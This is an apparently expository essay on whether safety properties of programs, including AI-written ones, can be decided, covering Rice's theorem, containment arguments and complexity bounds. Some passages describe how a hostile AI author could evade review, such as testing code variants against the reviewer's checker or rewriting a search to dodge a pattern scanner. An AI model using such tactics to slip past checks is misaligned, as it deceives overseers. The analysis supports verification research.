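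Every program maximizes some utility function, so this property is trivial, and Rice's theorem covers only nontrivial properties. A checker can decide it by always returning True.

### What running a program can confirm

Even when a property is undecidable, a reviewer might still be able to confirm one of the two answers. Anyone who runs a program sees only a finite part of its table, and the Rice–Shapiro theorem makes this limitation precise. A behavioral property is semi-decidable only if, for every program with the property, some finite set of input-output pairs guarantees it, whatever the rest of the table contains.

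Rice conjectured a version of this in the 1953 paper. One procedure for listing the programs with a given property is to start every program at once and add each one to the list as soon as its outputs include one of certain finite sets. Rice suspected that no such procedure could be more general, and later proofs confirmed this.

Here is how the theorem sorts three questions about detours past the shop, when the set of possible inputs is infinite:

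| Question about an arbitrary program | Can a method always confirm a "yes"? | Can a method always confirm a "no"? |
|---|---|---|
| Does it make a detour on at least one input? | Yes | No |
| Does it never make a detour? | No | Yes |
| Does it make a detour on every input? | No | No |

A reviewer can confirm that a program makes a detour by finding one input on which it does. The program may hang on some inputs, so the reviewer cannot wait for each run to finish before starting the next. One way around this is to run the program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. This eventually runs the program for any given number of steps on every input, so the reviewer will find a detour if there is one.

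No finite part of the table is enough to confirm that a program never makes a detour, because a later row could contain one. We can also show this limit without the Rice–Shapiro theorem. Suppose a program runs M and makes a detour only after M halts. The program never makes a detour exactly when M never halts, and no method can confirm this for every M that never halts.

It is even harder to decide whether a program makes a detour on every input. A program that makes its detour on day *n* unless M has halted within *n* steps will make one every day exactly when M never halts, so a "yes" can't always be confirmed. A "no" can't always be confirmed either. A single route without a detour would prove it, but the program might instead fail by never answering, and nobody can always distinguish that from a program that is merely slow.

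Testing also cannot confirm, in general, that a program behaves exactly like one already known to be dangerous. Franco and Gershenson prove that no procedure can list all and only the programs that match its behavior. A finite blacklist cannot include them all, because anyone can add unused code to a banned program and get endless variants with the same behavior.

### The argument that a superintelligence cannot be contained

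The best-known use of these ideas in AI safety concerns a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine that far surpasses the best human minds. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue as follows:

1. To contain a machine, one needs a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that determines whether running program *R* on input *D* would harm people. Here *D* is the state of the world. A second function blocks the run if it would do harm and allows it otherwise.
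2. Take any Turing machine *T* and any input *I*. Let HaltHarm be a program that runs *T* on *I* and then carries out an action that harms people. *T* harms nobody by itself, because it has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
3. If the function Harm existed, applying it to HaltHarm would solve the halting problem. So it doesn't exist.
4. A superintelligence must be able to simulate any program on any input, and at least one harmful action must be available to it.
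5. Therefore no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

The first three steps are correct and use the same construction as W, with a harmful action in place of the planner. Their implications depend heavily on the definition of containment, which requires that the machine be free to act whenever it would do no harm. A container that stops every harmful run and a few harmless ones fails by that definition, but most people would be very happy with it, and the proof doesn't rule it out. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that completely isolating a superintelligence would mean giving up its benefits. That is a fair objection to a container that blocks everything, but a container can block some harmless runs without blocking all of them.

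The other weak point is the assumption in step 4. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as train schedulers. They think this can't help with superintelligence, because problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change require machines with powerful sensors, unrestricted programming languages and the state of the world as input. Even if they are right, scheduling nurses is much more like scheduling trains than like solving those problems.

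Alfonseca and colleagues also compare the task to recognizing busy beavers. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that leaves the most symbols on an initially blank tape, among all machines that have the same number of states and eventually halt. No algorithm can recognize busy beavers of every size. When they wrote, busy beavers were known only for machines with up to four states, and about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. They thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence, with vastly more states, would be harder to judge than these.

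In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case of the busy beaver problem with a computer-checked proof. It took decades, but methods suited to individual machines eventually worked. Busy beavers are a poor guide to ordinary software, though, because the search for them selects machines whose behavior is most extreme for their size. A payroll system has far more states than any of these machines but is much easier to predict.

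### Arbitrary and particular programs

Within weeks, researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is perfectly predictable. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers can also choose to write code that is easy to analyze.

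Rice noted in 1953 that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) makes the same clarification. In an online discussion, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, a co-author of the Cambridge reply said more bluntly that the argument "proves too much", because it would imply that nobody can establish anything about any program.

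CSER recognizes that Alfonseca and colleagues tried to block this reply by assuming that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as subroutines. CSER responds that engineers could build an AI that doesn't. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people act for reasons and don't work through programs at random. CSER doesn't claim that AI systems will be easy to predict in practice, and it describes their unintended consequences as a great potential source of risk.

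In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites the original argument among the limits on monitoring AI systems, but accepts that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

CSER's suggestion about subroutines is harder to accept now than it was in 2021, because AI agents now routinely write and run programs. Franco and Gershenson consider an agent that runs a tool on the user's input and, if the tool finishes, runs a dangerous program. If the tool is an interpreter, which can run any program the user supplies, no algorithm can decide for every input whether the agent will reach the dangerous program. This result holds for one particular agent with a very short description, so it isn't enough to reply that engineers study particular systems. Restricting the agent to approved tools doesn't help much if they include an interpreter, because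 the agent can give it a dangerous program as data.

But anyone who read that agent's description would reject it immediately. It is undecidable which inputs lead to harm, but a reviewer doesn't need to know them to see that the agent contains a dangerous program that could run. The example would be more worrying if the dangerous part were hard to recognize, or if every useful program had to contain something similar.

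Franco and Gershenson consider the objection that a checker could be limited to a small collection of agents. They reply that picking out the agents on which it works is "the same problem in a different coat". This seems wrong if the checker is sound, meaning that it never approves an unsafe agent. Picking out exactly the safe agents would be the same problem, but a sound checker can pick out only some of them and reject the rest, which can be easy. For example, it could approve only programs built from parts that people already know how to check. Franco and Gershenson prove that every sound checker misses some safe agents, but these misses are only false alarms. They also say explicitly that they aren't arguing against the possibility of building safe agents.

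Gumbau Mezquita raises a different difficulty. People may be able to verify a fixed system at one moment, but no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the system's next change to its own code. This is a real obstacle for an AI that continually rewrites itself, but a hospital can forbid its nurse scheduler from modifying itself, or review each new version as a new program.

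It also matters less than it might seem that a general AI wrote the scheduler. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss predicting a general system, while the reviewer has to judge only the scheduler itself. The scheduler has no obvious need for an interpreter or for code downloaded after the review, and a reviewer can reject any program that runs code nobody has had the chance to read.

A more serious problem for CSER's reply is that the reviewer doesn't choose what the AI writes. CSER has in mind engineers who want others to understand their code, and notes that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. An AI with aims of its own might make that effort. It might also have a copy of the reviewer's checking tool, and could test variants on it until one with an unwanted goal passed.

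That could work against a checker that sometimes misses. Franco and Gershenson also build an agent that, like the program *q* in the halting proof, does the opposite of whatever a given checker predicts. Against a sound checker, though, this agent only causes another false alarm, which doesn't help a hostile author.

The reviewer can't control which programs are submitted but can decide which to accept. They can reject W without knowing whether M halts, simply by noticing a line whose result is never used and asking the AI to remove it. A more careful author would give M a plausible job, such as calculating weights that the planner needs, and the reviewer would then have to trust M, analyze it or reject the whole program. Rejecting it is reasonable for nurse scheduling, because people have written such programs for decades and a readable version almost certainly exists. If only the AI knows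 how to do the task, insisting on a readable program may mean having no program at all.

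## Properties of a program's inner workings

Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on a program's input-output behavior, so it doesn't limit a reviewer who rejects a scheduler because of a suspicious line in its text. It doesn't cover "contains an optimizer" either, because the search program A contains one and the lookup table B doesn't, yet both return the same routes. Some questions about a program's inner workings are very easy to decide, and others are as hard as the halting problem.

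*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses Rice's theorem to prove that inner alignment is undecidable, but it defines inner alignment as a behavioral property: whether a model's outputs, given its inputs, meet some requirement. Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the term, used it to mean that the objective of an optimizer inside a system matches the objective used to train the system. Two systems with identical outputs can differ in whether those objectives match.

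Gumbau Mezquita correctly gives having at most 100 states as an example of a decidable structural property, but goes wrong in the other direction by generalizing to all structural properties. Moyen and Simonsen (2017), in *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations*, point out that every set of programs is a property, so there are far more properties than algorithms, and most properties must be undecidable. Most of these properties can't be described in writing, though, so this counting argument doesn't show whether the ones a reviewer cares about are decidable.

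### Traits of machines

The physicist Matthew Fox works out the distinction in more detail in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. He defines a trait as any set of Turing machines, and calls behavioral traits "semantic" and all others "syntactic". Having exactly 100 states is syntactic, because adding an unused state changes the count but not the outputs. It is also easy to decide by counting the states in the rule table.

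Some syntactic traits are undecidable, however. Fox's example is having *n* states and halting on every input. A method that decided this for every *n* could be used to tell whether any given machine always halts, since one could count the machine's states and apply the method with that number. The argument needs *n* to vary, because a single *n* and a fixed set of symbols allow only finitely many rule tables. A finite list of answers would then decide the trait, even if nobody knew how to compile the list. "Has an even number of states and always halts" is undecidable without a varying *n*, because adding an unused state can make any machine's count even.

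Fox also proves that one kind of syntactic trait is always undecidable. The machines that have a trait fall into two groups. A machine is in the first group if every machine with the same behavior also has the trait, and in the second group otherwise. If the first group isn't empty and the second is finite but not empty, the trait is undecidable. This covers only traits that are behavioral apart from a finite number of exceptions. Containing an optimizer isn't such a trait, because its second group is infinite. That group includes program A, since B behaves identically and has no optimizer, and every copy of A with unused code added.

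Fox uses the distinction to criticize Alfonseca and colleagues' argument that containment is undecidable. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then give a harmless answer. Its outputs would match those of a machine that never wrote the secret, but anyone watching the tape would learn the secret. If containment requires preventing such leaks, it is a structural property, and Rice's theorem doesn't show that it is undecidable. Fox makes a similar point about intelligence, since few people would call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year to write each reply.

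Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but Alfonseca and colleagues also reduced the halting problem to containment directly. Suppose a program runs a machine *T* and then reveals the secret. If running *T* reveals nothing about the secret, the program is contained exactly when *T* never halts, even by Fox's stricter definition, so containment is still undecidable. A direct reduction like this works even if the property isn't behavioral, so we can try one for optimizers.

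### Whether a search ever runs

Suppose a reviewer has found program A's search in the text of a larger program and wants to know whether it will ever run. Program V, which made detours only once M had halted, needs just a small change to cover this case:

```
def r(parcels, day):
    if halts_within(M, day):     # run M for at most `day` steps
        return a(parcels)        # compare every possible order
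    return c(parcels)            # sort the house numbers
```

R eventually starts to search if M halts, and otherwise it sorts the house numbers every day. A tool that could decide, for every program, whether a given search in its code ever runs would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such tool exists. As with detours, a reviewer can always confirm that a search runs when it does, but can't always confirm that a search never runs.

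R always finishes, and on the straight road it returns the houses in ascending order whether or not M halts. The reviewer can know R's complete table of outputs and still be unable to find out whether R ever searches. Whether it searches would matter if somebody later updated the map that `distance` uses, because only the search's output depends on that map.

Compiler writers face a version of this problem with dead code, which is code that can never run. No algorithm can detect all of it, even in very simple languages. *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2021) considers programs that can only set a variable to zero, copy a variable, add one, test whether two values are equal, and branch freely, in which case the analysis has to allow for every branch. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide whether such a program ever reaches a given point. It proves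 the same for any other non-trivial condition on the values that the variables can have there.

These programs have no built-in test for whether two numbers differ, but they can check by counting. A program starts a counter at one more than either number and keeps adding one. The counter can reach the other number on some branch only if the two numbers differ. With this method, the language can compute anything a Turing machine can.

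*Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2022) mentions other structural questions that researchers have proved undecidable, such as whether two names in a program can refer to the same piece of memory.

### Patterns in the text

A tool can always decide whether a program's text contains a particular pattern. For example, it could flag any program that applies `min` to `permutations`. The text is finite, so the scan always finishes, and it flags both A and any program that includes A's code. But here is the same search in different words:

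```
def a2(left, route=()):
    if not left:
        return route
    best = None
    for house in left:
        option = a2(left - {house}, route + (house,))
        if best is None or distance(option) < distance(best):
            best = option
    return best
```

This program builds every possible order one house at a time and keeps the shortest, without using `min` or `permutations`, so the scanner does not flag it. The scanner also wrongly flags programs in which the pattern appears only in a comment. It could instead look for any subroutine that returns the shortest order, but whether a subroutine does so is a property of its behavior, so Rice's theorem applies again.

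To recognize every way of rewriting A, the scanner would need a definition of when two texts express the same procedure. One approach, from Moyen and Simonsen's paper, is to sort programs into groups that count as equivalent. If every program has its own group, a property can depend on the exact text, and many such properties are decidable. If each group contains all the programs that compute the same function, then by Rice's theorem the only decidable properties that never split a group are the trivial ones. Grouping programs by procedure falls somewhere between these two cases.

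One might count two programs as the same procedure if a series of small edits turns one into the other. This works well for some edits, such as renaming variables, because it's easy to check whether two programs differ only in their variable names. But for other edits, it can be impossible to tell whether such a series exists, even when each edit is easy to check.

Moyen and Simonsen prove that two easily checked relations can combine into an undecidable one. One relation links a Turing machine's configuration before each even-numbered step to its configuration after that step, and the other does the same for odd-numbered steps. Checking either relation involves only a single step. Alternating between them follows the whole computation, so deciding whether a chain of links leads from the starting configuration to a halting one would solve the halting problem.

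### Extensions of Rice's theorem

Several researchers have extended Rice's theorem to properties that depend partly on how a program works. In 2008, Andrea Asperti proved a version that accounts for a program's use of resources such as time. It applies to any set of programs where membership depends only on which function a program computes and how fast its resource use grows, ignoring constant factors. Any such set is undecidable unless it contains every program or none. For example, as Baldan and colleagues explain, no tool can decide for every program whether it sorts lists in time proportional to *n* log *n*.

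Asperti's theorem requires an interpreter that can run any program without changing how fast the program's resource use grows. Single-tape Turing machines have one, but multi-tape machines apparently don't.

If the delivery road could be any length, Asperti's theorem would apply to the property of returning the houses in ascending order with a running time that grows at the same rate as A's. But we could add a loop to C that counts up to the number of steps A would take. The new program would match A in outputs and running time without comparing any routes. So "contains an optimizer" doesn't satisfy the closure condition, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

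Moyen and Simonsen proved a theorem in 2019 that doesn't need the closure condition. In the restatement by Baldan and colleagues, it is enough that the property holds for every program that computes some function *f* and for no program that computes some other function *g*. Programs for the remaining functions can have the property or lack it in any combination. To see why such a property is undecidable, suppose a subroutine `check` could decide it, and consider this program:

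```
def d(parcels):
    if check(TEXT_OF_D):
        return g(parcels)
    return f(parcels)
```

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can obtain its own text. If `check` returns True, D computes *g*, so the correct answer was False. If `check` returns False, D computes *f*, so the correct answer was True.

For "contains an optimizer", it is hard to find *f* and *g*. If every search counts, no suitable *g* exists and the theorem doesn't apply, because anyone can add a search to a program for *g* and throw away the result. If a search counts only when the program returns what it found, *g* can be the function that is blank for every input, since its programs never return anything. But every program for *f* must then return the result of a search. Whether such an *f* exists is close to the agent structure problem, which has no general answer.

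Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang's own theorem replaces the table of outputs with a more general description of the program, which might include its cost or the values of its variables. A property is undecidable if it holds for every program with one description and for no program with another, provided that the descriptions meet two conditions:

1. Given two programs, one can mechanically build a third that feeds the first program's output into the second, and whose description is the one the second program would have with that input.
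2. There is an interpreter whose description, when it runs a program, is the same as that program's.

(They also prove a version that replaces the second condition with requirements about branching and unused variables.)

Both conditions hold for a narrow version of "contains an optimizer", in which a program counts if it calls a planner built into the programming language. For each input, the description records what the program returns and whether it called the planner, or is left blank if the program never finishes. The interpreter can preserve this description by calling the planner whenever the program it is running would. To meet the first condition, the combined program can simulate the first program using a handwritten copy of the planner in place of the built-in one, so that the description records only the second program's calls.

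The theorem then gives a stronger result than the one about R. Some programs return the ascending order and call the planner every time, while others return the same order and never call it. No tool that always finishes can tell these two kinds apart, even if it is allowed to give any answer about every other program.

The proof of the first condition assumes that the handwritten copy does not count as a call. If a search counts in any form, simulating the first program could itself be a search, and the combined program might have the wrong description.

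A property outside the theorem can still be undecidable. Baldan and colleagues give the number of different variables a program accesses as an example of a description that the theorem doesn't cover. The first condition implies that some program has a blank description, but this number exists even for programs that never finish. Suppose a program M uses *k* variables, and we add a line after it that reads all of them and one more. The whole program accesses *k* + 1 variables exactly when M halts, so for a large enough *k*, no tool can decide whether a program ever accesses *k* + 1 variables.

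### The versions compared

Whether "contains an optimizer" is decidable therefore depends on what it means:

| Version of the property | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The text contains a given pattern | Decidable | A tool can scan the text |
| A given search starts on a given input within a given number of steps | Decidable | A tool can run the program for that long and watch |
| A given search in the text runs on at least one input | Undecidable | Program R |
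| The program returns the result of a given search on at least one input | Undecidable | Program R |
| The program runs a search of any kind on at least one input | Depends on the definition of a search | M might itself be a search |

The last version is probably closest to what a reviewer wants to know. We can use R to show that it is undecidable only if running M never counts as a search. We can make M look very simple, because four instructions are enough to write any program: set a number to zero, add one, copy a number, and jump if two numbers are equal. The last version is undecidable under any definition that never counts such code as a search.

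But someone could translate A into those four instructions, and a good definition should probably still count the result as a search. Under such a definition, some choices of M would be searches, so we couldn't infer whether M halts from the fact that R searches. None of these theorems settles that case, partly because nobody has written the definition precisely enough. It would be surprising if the question were decidable, since it's undecidable whether a given line of code ever runs.

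Baldan and colleagues also apply their theorem to sound checkers. A checker that always reaches a verdict and approves only programs that never call the built-in planner must reject every program that uses the planner to return the ascending order. By the theorem, it must then reject at least one program for each other possible description. So for every computable function, the checker rejects some program that computes it without ever calling the planner. A rejection alone therefore doesn't establish anything about what the program does.

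If a program can call the planner only by name, a checker that rejects any program whose text contains that name is sound, and it approves at least one program for every computable function. It also rejects some harmless programs, such as R with an M that never halts, which contains the call but never reaches it. An author can get such a program approved by deleting the unused branch. A hostile author can also get a search approved by writing it out by hand, as in `a2`.

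## Programs with limited memory and running time

These undecidability results concern programs that may use unlimited memory and time. A real computer has a fixed amount of memory, so a program running on it has a finite number of possible states. If the program takes no further input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat forever. A tool can therefore decide whether the program halts by running it until it stops or repeats a state. This doesn't contradict the halting proof, because the tool needs more memory than the programs it checks and so can't check itself.

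Real computers are finite, but this helps a reviewer very little, because even a small program can have too many states to check. A program with 64 bytes of memory, enough to store about ten English words, has 2^512 possible states, or roughly 10^154. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Programs that always finish quickly can still have too many inputs to test. If the van's road has 64 houses, each day's input is 64 yes-or-no facts, and a computer that tests a billion inputs a second needs about 585 years to try all 2^64 possible inputs.

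In a 1952 radio discussion, the mathematician Max Newman objected that a machine has to solve a problem within a reasonable time, not "between now and eternity". Turing replied that time was "the one question which will involve all the real technical difficulty". The blogger pron quotes this exchange in *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*.

### How the cost grows

Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to answer a question grow with its length. A question is in the class P if some algorithm answers it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Trying every input is much slower, because each extra house on the road doubles the work.

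A program with no loops and a fixed number of input bits can be drawn as a Boolean circuit, a diagram of "and", "or" and "not" gates. Suppose the program sends the van past the shop whenever the day's parcels satisfy a certain logical formula, such as "house 3 or house 8 has a parcel, and house 8 or house 20 doesn't". To tell whether the van ever makes this detour, a reviewer has to find out whether any set of parcels makes the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, or SAT.

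SAT belongs to NP, the class of questions where every "yes" has short evidence that an algorithm can check quickly. Here the evidence is a set of parcels that triggers the detour. SAT is also NP-hard, which means that a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for every question in NP. A question that is both in a class and hard for it is called "complete" for that class. The opposite question, whether the program never makes a detour, is complete for coNP, where every "no" has such evidence. The asymmetry between detours and their absence therefore also holds for finite programs. One example proves that a program makes detours, but nobody knows of short evidence that always exists when it doesn't.

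Programs with loops can do much more with the same memory. Suppose the van's controller has *n* bits of memory and updates them by a fixed rule at every step. Deciding whether it ever reaches a given state is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer using memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP and coNP. The controller can take up to 2ⁿ steps to reach the state, so there may be no short proof even when the answer is yes.

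*Rice-Like Theorems for Automata Networks* (Gamard, Guillon and colleagues, 2021) proves the same for whether a system always settles into one resting state, wherever it starts. The proof builds a system that imitates a Turing machine with a tape of *n* cells while a counter runs alongside. If the machine accepts its input before the counter runs out, the system enters the resting state. Otherwise the counter returns to zero, the machine restarts, and the cycle repeats forever. Deciding whether the system always comes to rest therefore means deciding whether the machine accepts, and such a machine can solve any problem in PSPACE.

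A reviewer might also ask whether a program halts within a stated number of steps. If the number is small, the reviewer can run the program. But a number with 100 digits fits on two lines of paper, and no computer will ever take that many steps. Mathematicians have proved that, in the worst case, the time needed to answer this question grows exponentially with the length of the question as written. They have no such proof for the circuit and finite-state questions, which could still turn out to be in P.

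### Rice-like theorems for finite systems

Each of these results concerns one question, while Rice's theorem covers every behavioral property. Some researchers have looked for an equivalent of Rice's theorem for finite systems. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* credits the start of this search to Borchert and Stephan, who considered properties of a circuit that depend only on how many inputs make it output 1.

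Broader results are now available for automata networks, which are sets of components that each hold one of a few possible states and all update at once according to fixed rules. Biologists use them to model genes that switch each other on and off. A computer's memory can also be described this way, with each bit as a component. A configuration gives the state of every component, and the network's dynamics is a diagram with an arrow from each configuration to the next one.

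Here is a network of four bits, adapted from an example by Goubault–Larrecq and Perrot (2024), in *Rice-like complexity lower bounds for Boolean and uniform automata networks*:

```
def step(a, b, c, d):
    s = (a or b) and (not a or not b) and c
    return a, b, c, (not d) or s
```

The first three bits never change. If *s* is false, *d* flips at every step, so the network never settles. If *s* is true, *d* becomes true and stays true. The network therefore has a resting configuration exactly when some values of *a*, *b* and *c* make *s* true. Two combinations do this, the ones where *c* is true and exactly one of *a* and *b* is true. The same construction works for a formula with any number of variables, so a fast way to tell whether a network has a resting configuration would also be a fast way to solve SAT.

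Gamard and colleagues proved in 2021 that this extends beyond resting configurations. Their result covers every property of the dynamics expressible in first-order logic using only "this configuration leads to that one", "these two are the same", and phrases such as "for every configuration" and "there is a configuration". If infinitely many diagrams have the property and infinitely many lack it, then deciding it is NP-hard or coNP-hard. Otherwise, an algorithm can answer in constant time by checking a finite list of exceptions.

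Goubault–Larrecq and Perrot extended the theorem to networks made only of bits and to a richer logic that can also refer to sets of configurations. This logic can express that a chain of steps leads from one configuration to another, which first-order logic can't. Restricting the components to bits makes a few properties trivial. For example, no network of bits has one resting configuration and all its others in pairs that alternate forever, because that would require an odd number of configurations. Their 2025 paper, *Circuit metaconstruction in logspace for Rice-like complexity lower bounds*, also shows that the translation from SAT needs very little working memory.

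The general proof works much like the four-bit example. In *Hardness of monadic second-order formulae over succinct graphs*, Gamard, Guillon and colleagues (2023) show that each property has a fixed pattern of configurations whose presence determines whether a system has the property, whatever the rest of the diagram looks like. Given a formula with *s* variables, they construct a system with one block of configurations for each of the 2^*s* assignments. A block contains the decisive pattern if its assignment makes the formula true, and a neutral pattern otherwise. The system's code stays short because it only has to evaluate the formula for the current block's assignment. Deciding whether the system has the property therefore also decides whether any assignment makes the formula true.

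That paper also covers systems where a configuration can have several possible successors. For these systems, the theorem has an extra condition: roughly, there must be infinitely many tree-like examples with the property and infinitely many without it. Without this condition, some nontrivial properties are neither NP-hard nor coNP-hard, under plausible assumptions.

Some non-trivial properties are probably not PSPACE-hard, even in a kind of network whose components update in a more complicated order. *Foundations of block-parallel automata networks* (2025) shows that finding any particular pattern in the dynamics of these networks is PSPACE-complete, but deciding whether every configuration leads to a different next one is only coNP-complete.

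The theorems cover only properties of the diagram's shape, as Goubault–Larrecq and Perrot acknowledge, and this limits how far they apply to the hospital. They cover whether the program has a state in which it gets stuck, but not whether it sends the van past the shop, because that depends on what a particular configuration means. ALARICE's *Bornes de complexité générales pour les systèmes dynamiques finis* (2026), a set of slides from a French research project, reports a version that allows some additional relations between configurations, such as a partial order. We don't need such a theorem for detours, because we can translate SAT directly into a question about them.

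Containing an optimizer is harder to classify. Unlike a table of inputs and outputs, the dynamics includes every intermediate step, so programs A and C have different diagrams even when they return the same routes. But the arrows have no labels, and nothing in the diagram indicates that one configuration holds a route and another holds its length, so it is hard to see how anyone could define a search from the arrows alone.

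### The argument from Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita's paper of June 2026 responds to Melo and colleagues, who suggested avoiding undecidability by limiting AI systems to finite programs that always halt. He argues that finiteness doesn't help, for a deeper reason than the computation needed to check a program. He accepts that a tool can check any one finite system by exhaustive search. He then applies Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure.

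A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them. The record of a completed computation is one example. Its objects are moments and tape cells, and its relations specify which symbol each cell holds at each moment. For any Turing machine M, one can write a sentence that describes a run of M from its start to a halt. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when M halts. The sentence's negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts, and no algorithm can confirm that for every machine that never halts.

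The theorem is correct, but the conclusion about AI assumes that the guarantee must cover computers of every finite size. The hospital needs one only for the computer it has, or at most for any computer it might buy. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a self-modifying AI could reach a configuration that nobody had checked. But a program that rewrites itself on a given computer only moves that computer from one state to another, so checking all of the computer's states would cover the rewritten program too. The guarantee could fail if the program acquired more memory, but the hospital can prevent that or do a new check if it happens.

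Even a guarantee for every size is sometimes possible, because the theorem rules out only a method that works for all sentences. For example, a proof that a sorting routine works covers lists of any length.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking a single finite system is intractable, but the conclusion is too strong. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that specifications for a general AI need a logic powerful enough to express any problem in PSPACE, and concludes that, if P and PSPACE differ, some of these specifications have no checking method faster than exponential time. That doesn't follow, because a difference between P and PSPACE would rule out only polynomial time. Many growth rates, such as *n* raised to the power log *n*, lie between polynomial and exponential. The assumption about specifications is also doubtful for ordinary software, where a requirement such as "no nurse works two shifts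 in a row" is easy to check on any roster.

The paper uses chess as an example. Chess has about 10^44 positions, too many for any computer to examine. But the complexity theorems concern boards of growing size, not the ordinary board with its fixed 64 squares, so they don't rule out finding a short proof that White can force a draw.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Complexity theorems describe the hardest programs of each size. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that verifying an AI system's safety is coNP-complete, and concludes that no clever shortcut will remove the difficulty. The coNP result is plausible, since asking whether any input leads to a catastrophe is much like asking whether any set of parcels leads to a detour. The conclusion is much too strong, because a question can be coNP-complete even if almost every program people write is easy to check.

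The size of a SAT formula is a poor guide to its difficulty. Engineers who check chips and software regularly translate their questions into formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, and programs called SAT solvers often answer them in minutes by exploiting the formulas' structure. But suppose a hospital wants 14 nurses to cover 15 shifts, with at most one shift each. Written in the obvious way, this is a formula with only 210 variables, one for each pairing of a nurse and a shift. Many standard solvers struggle to show that it has no solution, even though a person can see immediately that there are too few nurses. So a formula that is hard for one method may be easy for another.

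NP-hardness doesn't imply that exhaustive search is the best method. Gamard and colleagues wrote in 2021 that probably nothing is significantly faster for the questions they studied, but they did not prove this. Finding the shortest route on an arbitrary street map is NP-hard, and program A would need about 77 years to compare every order of 20 parcels. A well-known method from 1962 stores the best way to visit each subset of the houses and builds longer routes from shorter ones. It needs roughly 20² × 2^20 steps, or about 420 million, which takes under a second at a billion steps a second. Its running time is still exponential, so it becomes impractical at around 50 parcels, though the hospital's van may never carry that many.

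Much of this theory also rests on unproved assumptions. Nobody knows whether P equals NP or whether P equals PSPACE. Most researchers expect all of these classes to differ, for good reasons, including decades of failed attempts to find fast algorithms. But widely held assumptions about complexity do sometimes fail. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two of them in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. These were that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about *n*² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points on a map takes about *n*³. Researchers had used both for years to argue that other problems were hard. The paper lowers the exponents only to 1.9992 and 2.9995, so the practical gain is negligible, and neither result bears directly on P and NP.

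A solver's success on typical programs is reassuring only if the code's author is honest, since a hostile author could look for a program that the solver can't handle. The reviewer could keep such a program out by rejecting every program on which the solver runs out of time, but this would cause more false alarms.

### Predicting a single run

So far the difficulty has come from having to consider many inputs or states, but predicting what one program does on one input can also be hard. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns's 1965 time hierarchy theorem shows that no general method is much faster than running the program.

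The proof is a timed version of the halting proof. Suppose a subroutine could report, in far fewer than *n* steps, whether any given program halts within *n* steps. We could then write a program that calls the subroutine on itself and does the opposite. If the answer is yes, it idles for *n* steps and so halts too late. If the answer is no, it stops at once, well within the limit because the subroutine was so quick. The subroutine is wrong either way. (A rigorous version has to allow for the extra time that one machine needs to simulate another, as pron notes.)

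pron summarizes the result by saying that you can't know what a program will do faster than by running it. That is true of methods that must work for every program, but not of particular programs. The loop that adds up the whole numbers takes a billion steps to reach a billion, for example, while the formula for the same sum gives the answer at once. Whether such a shortcut exists depends on the program, and finding one may take real insight.

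The busy beaver function shows how unpredictable a short program can be. Let *f*(*n*) be the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with *n* states takes before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. For five states, the value is 47,176,870. If an algorithm could compute *f*(*n*), or an upper bound on it, for every *n*, it could decide whether a machine halts by running it for that many steps and checking whether it had stopped. No algorithm can decide this for every machine, so *f* must grow faster than any computable function. As pron points out, the length of the shortest proof that a machine halts also grows faster than any computable function of the machine's size, in the worst case.

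Six states are already enough to produce a machine that nobody fully understands. bbchallenge's *Cryptids* lists machines whose behavior follows a simple rule but leads to an unsolved mathematical problem. One of them, Antihydra, does the equivalent of this:

```
n, odd, even = 8, 0, 0
while odd <= 2 * even:
    if n % 2 == 1:
        odd += 1
    else:
        even += 1
    n = 3 * n // 2
```

The program multiplies a number by one and a half, rounds down, and repeats. It stops once it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. The numbers look random, with about as many odd as even, so the program almost certainly runs forever. Nobody has proved that it does, and determining *f*(6) requires settling whether it stops.

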